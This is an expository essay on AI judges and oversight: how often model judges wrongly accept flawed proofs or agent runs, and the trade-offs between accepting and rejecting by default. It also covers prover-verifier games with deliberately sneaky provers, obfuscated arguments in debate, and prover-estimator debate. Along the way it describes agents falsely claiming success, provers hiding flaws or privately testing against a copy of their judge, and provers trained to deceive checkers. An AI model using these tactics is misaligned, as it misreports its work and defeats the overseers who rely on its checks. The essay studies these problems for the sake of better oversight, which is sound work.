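Newer judges do better but mostly err in the same direction. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. People had determined that 57% of the runs failed. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of the failed runs, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 54%. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's account of what it did. Removing the text of its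 reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, whereas altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A judge can therefore easily miss a failure when the agent ends the run by confidently claiming success.

Polish also misleads AI judges of proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a grader with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, it scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on a scale that runs to 7. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs with sophisticated presentation but fundamental errors. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Under a stricter rubric that penalized shortcuts through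 advanced theorems, the average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926.

Not every judge leans toward accepting in every subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave lower scores than the experts, who accepted standard steps without a full derivation. Sun and colleagues also found a few strict judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which caught more failed runs but rejected more successful ones. An operator therefore has to measure how often each judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects solutions in each subject. When a judge is forced to give a verdict, the operator also can't tell from a false acceptance whether the judge was confident or was unsure and gave the prover the benefit of the doubt.

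### Voting, vetoes and corrected estimates

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only when each judge is right more often than wrong, and Jain and colleagues found that most judges are usually wrong on invalid comments. If 14 judges each caught 25% of the invalid comments independently, a rule that accepts a comment when at least eight judges call it valid would catch only about 4% of the invalid ones. The real judges' errors were not independent. Some flaws were obvious to most of them, so the vote caught 19.2%, but all 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

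Iyengar found that the effect of voting depends on the subject. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine calls instead of one call to a random judge raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut that rate by a quarter. Voting makes accepted answers less likely to be correct whenever it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for correct answers.

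Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges object. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. They mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments are valid, so that developers can choose between models. The largest error in this estimate was 2.8 percentage points with the veto, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after they had repaired badly formatted verdicts.

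Such an estimate can be accurate even when most of the invalid comments pass. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, this veto would wrongly pass about 52 of them and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. It would approve about 935 comments when 925 are valid, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

Their second correction, a regression, uses the judges' error rates to estimate how many comments are valid. Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. If it approves 94% of a new model's comments, about 90% of that model's comments must be valid. The regression fits such equations for all the models and judges at once, using human labels to constrain the judges' rates. With labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points, compared with a largest error of 15.8 points when it had no labels.

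The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. If the flaws in a new model's comments were harder to spot and the judge approved 90% of the invalid ones, the same 94% approval rate would mean that only 67% of the comments were valid. The method also corrects only the total, so an operator still would not know which comments to reject.

### When the prover hides its flaws

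In the running example, the judge at first catches 300 of the 400 flawed solutions. It is undecided on 300 others, of which 100 are flawed. Suppose the prover then learns to make the flaws in the 300 caught solutions hard to see, without solving any more problems. The judge still clears 400 correct solutions, but it is now undecided on 600, of which 400 are flawed. Under default acceptance, it accepts every solution, just as if there were no judge, and the flawed share of accepted work rises from one in seven to two in five.

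If both errors do equal damage, default acceptance was the better policy at first, with 100 mistakes against 200 for default rejection. Now that the prover has hidden 300 flaws, default acceptance makes 400 mistakes, while default rejection still makes 200. Default acceptance becomes the worse policy once the prover has hidden more than 100 flaws, because more than half of the undecided cases are then flawed.

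An operator who sees only the verdicts might welcome this change, because the acceptance rate has risen from 70% to 100%, as it would if the prover had improved. The share of undecided cases is a better warning sign, since it has doubled from 30% to 60%. Harder problems could also raise that share, but either cause is worth investigating. The judge therefore has to record which solutions it confirmed and which it accepted by default.

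Mistakes can also become harder to catch as models improve, even when nobody is hiding them. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of short programming tasks, using a longer set of tests to check which programs were correct. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Across all 17 models, this rate was strongly correlated with ability.

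Judges that give scores instead of verdicts can adjust for this. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 such judges passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would produce. These judges, too, therefore need to be recalibrated for a new prover.

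### Many attempts at a hard problem

A prover can also get flawed work accepted by trying often. Let *s* be the share of its attempts that are correct, *t* the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of flawed ones that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a share *st* is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *s*)*f* is flawed and accepted. The flawed share of accepted work is therefore

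(1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *st*).

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this is about 5% when half of the attempts are correct and about 85% when one in a hundred is. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the hard problem has far more flawed attempts for it to let through.

Low solve rates are realistic for open problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) took 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. An AI verifier narrowed these down, and human experts checked the rest. The work settled the status of 13 problems, 5 with apparently new solutions and 8 by finding existing ones. If 13 in 700 were the solve rate per attempt, about 75% of the solutions this judge accepted would be flawed.

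The value of *f* can also be much higher than 0.05. The judges that Iyengar analyzed on MATH-500 accepted about 51% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. At those rates, 35% of accepted work would be flawed if half of the attempts were correct, and 98% would be flawed if only one in a hundred were correct.

Suppose the prover keeps submitting attempts until the judge accepts one. The next table uses the better judge, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, on a problem where one attempt in a hundred is correct.

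| Attempts allowed | Nothing accepted | Correct solution accepted | Flawed solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 15% | 84% |

A hundred attempts include at least one correct solution 63% of the time, but the judge usually accepts a flawed one first. Only 15% of the solutions this judge accepts are correct, so more attempts cannot raise the chance of a correct result above 15%. Iyengar proves that this limit holds whenever the system submits a random accepted solution and attempts at the same problem are independent.

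Researchers were already warning against accepting solutions just because no flaw was found in 2024, when repeated attempts had become a popular way to get more out of weak models. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) cautioned that software tests can pass wrong programs and fail right ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave a right program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program was greater than the value of a right one.

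The best number of attempts is finite because problems differ in difficulty. If every problem had the same solve rate, each attempt would have the same expected value, so it would be best either to continue until the judge accepted a solution or never to start. When difficulty varies, the judge accepts solutions to the easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 50% and the other half 1%. With the same judge, 14% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are flawed, compared with 81% of those accepted on the tenth.

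*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that mathematical solutions accepted by an automatic verifier were more often flawed when acceptance took more attempts. Human experts judged 28% of solutions flawed when the first acceptance came on the second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. A model judge with 32 billion parameters judged only 24% of that last group flawed, so using such a model to audit accepted work could badly understate the problem.

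The number of earlier failures is evidence about a solution, even though the solution itself doesn't show it. A judge given this number can require stronger grounds for acceptance after each failed attempt. On the software issues, Iyengar's planning method submitted everything when the agent had one attempt, applied a lenient filter when it had two, and used a stricter filter when it had four or more. Raising the standard this way works only if the judge receives every attempt. A prover with its own copy of the judge could test solutions privately, discard the failures, and submit the one that passes as its first attempt.

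### When default acceptance is defensible

Accepting undecided cases is justified only if enough of them are correct to pass Chow's threshold for accepting over rejecting. Applying that threshold to all submissions would be misleading. In the running example, 60% of all submissions are correct both before and after the prover changes, but the correct share of undecided cases falls from two-thirds to one-third. An expert could detect this drop by grading a random sample of undecided cases. In a sample of 30, about 10 would be flawed before the change and about 20 after.

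Default acceptance also requires that errors do little harm or are easy to undo in time. When a false acceptance did nine times the damage of a false rejection, the threshold was 90%. Suppose that later tests catch nine in ten of the flawed solutions before they do harm, and that undoing each one does half the damage of a false rejection. The average loss from a false acceptance then falls from 9 times that of a false rejection to 1.35 times, and the threshold falls to 57%. Default acceptance would then suit the original 300 undecided cases, but still not the 600. The later tests would barely reduce the loss if they missed the same flaws as the judge.

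The prover should have little to gain from the judge's approval, or few chances to learn how to get it. The prover also needs a limit on attempts. Trębacz and colleagues use their tolerant policy only for reviews that people read. For the automated checks that help train their coding models, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means false alarms.

Finally, people who use accepted work need to know what acceptance means. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A label such as "no flaw found" makes that mistake less likely than "approved" does, and the next reviewer can see from it that the solution still needs checking.

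## Rejecting until the solution is shown to be sound

Rejecting by default puts the burden of proof on the prover, which gives a prover with a correct solution a reason to explain it clearly. However, the judge may reject correct solutions that are hard to explain, and the policy does not stop it from confidently accepting flawed ones.

### The argument for counting doubt against the prover

The case for default rejection has four premises:

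1. The prover knows more about its solution than the judge does, including which steps it worked out and which it guessed.
2. The prover can choose how clearly to present the solution. It can spell out a difficult step, or write "clearly" and move on.
3. The prover gains from acceptance, and a clear presentation takes extra effort.
4. The judge rejects whatever it cannot confirm, and the prover expects it to keep doing so.

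Suppose the prover gets 10 points when the judge accepts its solution, and the effort of rewriting a correct but obscure solution takes away 3 points. If the judge accepts by default, the prover gets 10 for the obscure version and only 7 if it rewrites it. If the judge rejects by default, the prover gets nothing for the obscure version and 7 for the rewritten one. The prover would also get 10 for a solution with a well-hidden flaw under default acceptance, but it gets nothing for one under default rejection, so it then does better to look for a correct solution.

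The first premise is doubtful for language models, which often don't know which of their steps are wrong. Training can make up for this, because it reinforces whatever style of solution the judge confirms, whether or not the prover understands why. The fourth premise is harder to maintain than it looks. In the running example, two-thirds of the undecided solutions are correct, so a judge that considers them one at a time, and regards accepting a flawed solution as no worse than rejecting a correct one, has good reason to accept them. If the prover expects this, it has no reason to rewrite its solutions.

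### When silence is bad news

Paul Milgrom studied the same incentive in markets in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a seller knows how good a product is and can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so the seller reveals everything.

For example, suppose five sellers have goods worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and each can prove the value for free. If buyers pay the average of 60 for goods without proof, the sellers of the two best goods will prove their value. The remaining goods are worth 40 on average, so the seller of the good worth 60 will prove its value too. The average then falls to 30, so the seller of the good worth 40 does the same, and only the worst good is left without proof. Buyers are therefore right to assume that an unproven good is worth 20, the lowest value.

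An undecided solution would be an equally bad sign if every prover with a correct solution could easily prove it correct. But suppose each proof costs a seller 25. The sellers of the two best goods still pay for proof, but the seller of the good worth 60 would keep only 35 and does better to stay silent. The three goods sold without proof are worth 40 on average, and a buyer who assumes that each is worth 20 is wrong about two of them. Robert Verrecchia (1983) analyzed this effect for companies that find disclosure costly. Ronald Dye (1985) studied investors who cannot tell whether a company's managers have any information to release. Managers with bad news can then stay silent without revealing that they have any.

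A prover may be right but unable to show it. It may have found the right answer by a long numerical search that the judge cannot repeat, or its proof may be clear only to a reader who knows three other papers. It may also detect that an opponent's argument contains an error but be unable to locate it. Debate researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

In the running example, a judge that rejects by default will reject 200 correct solutions unless the prover can make them clearer. The 100 flawed solutions are assumed to stay undecided in the table, because no honest rewriting can show them to be sound.

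| Correct undecided solutions that the prover makes clear | Correct solutions still rejected | Chance that a remaining undecided solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 67% |
| 50 | 150 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 180 | 20 | 17% |

If both errors do equal damage, default rejection is better than default acceptance once the prover can clarify more than half of the 200. If a false acceptance does nine times the damage of a false rejection, default rejection is better in every row. However, the solutions that stay unclear are probably the hardest or most unusual ones, which are also the hardest to replace.

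### Training a judge that a prover cannot fool

Unlike the seller in Milgrom's model, who cannot lie, a language model can write a false step as easily as a true one. Rejecting by default therefore rewards clarity only if the judge never confirms a false step; otherwise, it rewards solutions that merely look clear.

Anil and colleagues designed prover-verifier games to train a judge that meets this condition. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes. They therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. The researchers want soundness, which they call perfect precision, to be guaranteed, but require only that completeness, or perfect recall, be possible. This puts the burden of proof on the prover, because the verifier must avoid every false acceptance by itself but relies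 on the prover to supply the right proof to avoid false rejections.

A verifier that commits to its strategy first can adopt a sound and complete rule, because the prover's best response will be to send correct proofs. If the verifier instead chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can give the right answer every time and learn nothing about checking proofs. If both sides choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores proofs and a prover that gains nothing by sending good ones.

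Anil and colleagues tested the idea by having a verifier with a limited view decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages against it, and it accepted almost no false claims. Under the same attack, a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them, although both verifiers had looked accurate during training.

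The theory held up less well than the experiment. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that equilibria match sound protocols only when the strategies each side may use are tightly restricted. Without those restrictions, a game can settle on an invalid protocol even when a valid one is available. They propose letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory, a single message can establish only claims that have a short proof, such as what the factors of a number are, while a conversation can establish many more, such as which player can force a win in certain board games.

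### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI researchers brought the game to written solutions in 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of training had four steps:

1. A small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data include solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
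2. A much larger prover receives one of two roles at random. As the helpful prover, it earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the sneaky prover, it earns its reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. In the main runs, training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. Both models return to their original weights, and the next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

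The reward penalizes solutions that the verifier doubts, even if they are correct and come from the helpful prover. Any solution that scores below the average of its batch gets a fixed penalty of −1. A milder version gave that penalty only to solutions that did not fit the prover's assigned role, and it worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

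Their theorem concerns an idealized game in which the verifier commits first and a prover may use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. The game is at an equilibrium exactly when it has both completeness, meaning the helpful prover is always correct and always accepted, and soundness, meaning every wrong solution gets a score of zero. The proof of soundness starts from the fact that, at an equilibrium, the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it receives, because a perfect rule is among its options. If some wrong solution scored above zero, the sneaky prover could gain by submitting it, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

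However, a weak judge may be unable to implement a perfect rule, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find an equilibrium. The experiments test how close training gets. When the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also trained three kinds of separate attackers. After the initial round, none of them fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps, but two kinds could still fool the smaller verifier until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of the same size can predict its mistakes.

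The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgments. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. In the prover-verifier game, the contractors' speed and accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those from the original model, and more of them were correct.

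The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Contractors became worse at spotting them in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. If the effect is real, the training produces one model that is better at explaining and another that is better at deceiving people.

Training the prover to write clearly also made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover from the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only for correct answers. Default rejection can therefore lose correct solutions because the prover never finds them, and a count of false rejections would not include these losses.

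Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right on only 22.3%, though this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. The translated solutions were shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. If the result holds for stronger models, making solutions clear will require extra work after the problem is solved but won't limit which problems the prover can solve.

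Other recent work skips the training and lets one off-the-shelf model question another. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the exchange to decide whether to report an answer or abstain, and warns that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not apply to such models.

### Proof checkers and what they leave undecided

A formal proof checker rejects proofs by default. Lean's core, called the kernel, rejects a correct argument with one missing step just as it rejects a wrong argument, however well it is written. The prover has to fill every gap. This used to be so laborious that few mathematicians did it, but AI models now do much of the work.

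In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science with complete Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, studied what people still had to check. Lean establishes that a proof supports a formal statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. The statements took up only 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes for the proofs, but they introduced 218 definitions of their own, often where Lean's shared library already had a standard version. A reader had to compare each definition with the usual meaning.

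Kallel and El Louadi describe a small but important difference between the formal statement and the intended one in Flyspeck, a careful formal proof about how densely spheres can be packed. The formal statement gave a bound with a constant that could vary between packings, but the intended statement needed a single constant for all packings. The proof was valid for the statement as written, so the checker accepted it.

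One of the ten August results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. Four weeks after the release, outsiders were still disputing whether it captured the conjecture, and Kallel and El Louadi found no public record of a qualified specialist reading it and giving a verdict. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by AI agents. By contrast, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May, five mathematicians published on the same day a version that they had checked themselves. Two cases from one company cannot show how common such disputes will be, but the first shows that a complete formal proof does not prevent them.

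Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can, even in principle, verify that a formal statement matches an informal question. The check would require a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. This rules out a proof that the two match, but a model can still provide useful evidence by comparing the statement with the original question and pointing out a suspicious definition. If it finds no discrepancy, it is as undecided as any other judge that has found no flaw.

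A formal statement can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI released a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces.

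An operator could also apply the burden of proof to formal statements, by refusing any that redefines a notion from the shared library without a good reason. This would encourage provers to use definitions that many people have already examined. Some of the August statements needed only three definitions of their own, while one used 60. Kallel and El Louadi also propose that journals require a named expert to certify that the statement matches the question, and that published results be labelled with how far this checking has gone.

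### A skeptical tone is not a standard of evidence

For informal solutions, an easy way to make a judge stricter is to tell it to be skeptical. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested instructions of this kind as part of a larger study of debate. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers by a 122-billion-parameter one to 976 programming problems. The original prompt had four special instructions:

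- Trace the program on an example before giving a verdict.
- Treat the other model's defense of its answer as biased.
- Call the program wrong only if there is a concrete input on which it fails.
- Lean toward "correct" when in doubt.

The researchers then removed all four instructions. The judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and wrong programs, rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when the judge saw only the program, and from 0.69 to 0.77 when it also saw the other model's defense. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in their summary of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the skeptical prompt had greatly increased false rejections with little gain in precision.

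This prompt was nominally a form of default acceptance, since it told the judge to reject a program only with a failing input and to favor the program when in doubt. The judge seems to have satisfied the rule by inventing failing inputs. In a sample of debates where it had rejected programs that both debaters considered correct, it often made up such an input and then made arithmetic mistakes while tracing it. The judge was not in doubt in these cases, so the instruction about doubt never applied. Running the program on the supposed failing input would probably have exposed many of the mistakes.

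The comparison does not isolate the effect of tone, because the researchers removed all four instructions at once. The effect also depends on the judge. Removing the instructions made almost no difference for a 122-billion-parameter judge, but it lowered the score of a 20-billion-parameter judge from OpenAI's gpt-oss family from 0.79 to 0.72 when that judge saw only the program, perhaps partly because the instructions had helped it format its verdicts. An operator therefore has to test a stricter prompt on both correct and flawed solutions before using it. A critic that gains from rejections can also exploit a judge that rejects too readily.

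Unlike a warning to be suspicious, a rule that requires evidence specifies in advance what the prover must supply and how the judge will check it. In the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, only a passed check counts toward acceptance. The reviewer may ask for clarification and use the answer to help choose the next check, but an eloquent answer does not count as evidence. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check.

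Such a rule can still reject correct work. Suppose a false claim has at most a one-in-two chance of passing each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Requiring ten passes then reduces the chance of accepting it to less than one in a thousand. But a true claim also has to pass all ten, and it can fail if the prover answers badly or the reviewer makes a mistake. If it passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. If clearer answers raise the pass rate for each check to 99%, it passes all ten about 90% of the time, and the protection against false claims stays the same.

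## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Default rejection does the least harm when a prover with a correct solution can make it easy to check, but sometimes the prover can't. An argument may have so many steps that the judge can check only a few, while one wrong step would leave the conclusion unsupported. Even an expert who is sure that the conclusion is false may be unable to say which step is wrong. A prover can build this kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, for a false claim, and the judge often cannot tell it from an honest argument of the same length. A form of debate introduced in 2025 gives the prover no reward on average for obfuscated arguments, but it also fails to reward honest arguments that depend on every step.

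### Debates about physics

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a judge to supervise models that know more than it does. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with each disputed subclaim until they reach one the judge can check. The judge can then settle a dispute over a huge argument by checking a small part of it, provided the opponent can tell which subclaims lead to the mistake.

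*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests in which people acted as debaters and judges, arguing over physics problems such as one about a ball on a string. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected for careful people who knew less physics than the debaters. At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or changing what their words meant. The researchers added rules against each trick. For example, an opponent could question one of the debater's teammates who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, so the debater could no longer pick a convenient meaning afterwards.

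These rules did not prevent obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they published had around 30 steps each, even with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities on the final steps differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too demanding.

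Honest experts sometimes can't locate the flaw in an argument because their reasons for believing something may differ from any explanation a layperson can follow. A physicist may recognize the right answer from having solved hundreds of similar problems. But the judge needs a chain of small, explicit steps, and the physicist's experience may not help much in finding a mistake in someone else's chain.

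### One mistake among a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim *F*. It picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either side can tell, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Because *F* is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and if *A* is true, the second is. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims. Only one is false, and even the debater who built the argument doesn't know which. The debater in the physics debates used a less formal method, repeatedly choosing a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and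 would have about an even chance of being true otherwise.

If a judge checks 20 of the 1,024 claims at random, it will find the false one only 2% of the time. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, then finds that all 20 claims are true. It should then be about 50.5% sure the argument is honest. To reach the 90% threshold from the earlier examples, it would have to check about 910 claims.

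In an ordinary debate, the opponent points to the bad step, so the judge doesn't have to find it. When nobody can locate the flaw, an honest opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about an honest argument, so the judge hears the same exchange in both cases. An honest debater could help the judge tell them apart by convincing it that the opponent would have been able to find a mistake if there were one. But the opponent might not have been able to, or the debater may know that the opponent could only from experience it cannot pass on to the judge.

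### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A primality test can quickly show that it is not prime but, unlike the earlier proof for 221, does not reveal its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater reports that the test found RSA-2048 composite. It defends the test by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*.

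The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest claims is false, because the test has shown that factors exist. But it can't say which. If it could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, it could find the smaller factor in about a thousand halvings. The dishonest debater likewise replies that one of the two claims about the test must be false, but that it doesn't know which. The judge doesn't have time to check every part of both arguments, or it wouldn't need a debate. If both sides keep splitting their claims, every part of the honest argument that the judge checks will be true, and so will almost every part of the dishonest one.

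Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments differ in an obvious way. Checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is evidence it is right, whereas failing to find a factor is no surprise even when factors exist. A judge could learn to distrust arguments whose flaws would be this hard to find. They considered their physics examples more worrying because they saw no comparable difference there. They also pointed out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

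One reader suggested that the honest debater could open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest side could always make its case. An expert may sense that an approach will make a problem messy but be unable to justify this to a judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explored a test of whether the prover can answer the questions in its own argument. The opponent multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Since the opponent knows the answer, it can expose a prover that falsely claims to know it. The test requires questions that the opponent can answer and the prover cannot distinguish from the real ones. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, producing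 even one such question is too hard. A reader also objected that the prover could reply that it doesn't know, and the researchers acknowledged they could not yet make the method work.

### What each default does

A judge that accepts by default would accept the 1,024-claim argument 98% of the time after checking 20 claims. The prover can build such an argument without special insight into the subject, as long as it has enough plausible statements that nobody can settle. If the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, the prover can get almost as much reward for a false answer as for a true one.

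A judge that rejects by default blocks arguments whose flaw nobody can locate, but it also rejects every honest argument that is equally long and equally dependent on each step. A dishonest opponent can then win easily by insisting that a long argument probably contains a mistake. The case for default rejection relies on the prover being able to clear up the judge's doubts. Here the prover may have no way to do that, because each step may already be clear and the judge still can't check them all.

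Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge might be able to trust only two kinds of argument. One is short enough for someone to find any flaw by searching. The other is robust, meaning its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. For example, if a false conclusion required 30% of the steps to be wrong, 20 random checks would find a wrong step 99.9% of the time. The debate protocol that followed uses robust arguments.

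### A debate about probabilities

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. This opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true, and the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The full protocol appears in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) and works as follows:

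1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
4. The protocol compares the estimator's probability for the claim with what its probabilities for the subclaims imply. If the first figure is wrong in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it is wrong in the other direction, the prover loses.
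5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim.
6. When a claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so the judge's final answer counts most. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more the estimator agrees with the prover's opening answer.

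Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims. The argument needs all ten to be true, but exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is almost certainly false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because the estimator expects exactly one mistake. The prover can pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true, and the prover gains 10 points for the gap between 90% and 100%. One time in ten it is false, and the prover loses 90 points. The prover gains nothing on average, and would do no better by saying that 90% is too high. The estimator therefore wins without locating the flaw, whereas in the older form of debate it would have had to guess which of the ten subclaims was false.

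### Why the argument must be stable

Suppose the prover honestly claims that caffeine improves learning, and cites five independent trials. The claim counts as true if at least three of the trials are sound. All five are sound, and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator says the claim has a 30% chance of being true.

The estimator then has to give probabilities for the trials, and it loses whichever probabilities it gives. If it gives each trial 95%, the claim must be at least 92% likely, which contradicts the 30%, and the prover gains from the difference of at least 62 points. To stay consistent with 30%, the estimator has to give at least one trial 58% or less. The prover then picks that trial, the judge confirms that it is sound, and the prover gains from a difference of at least 42 points.

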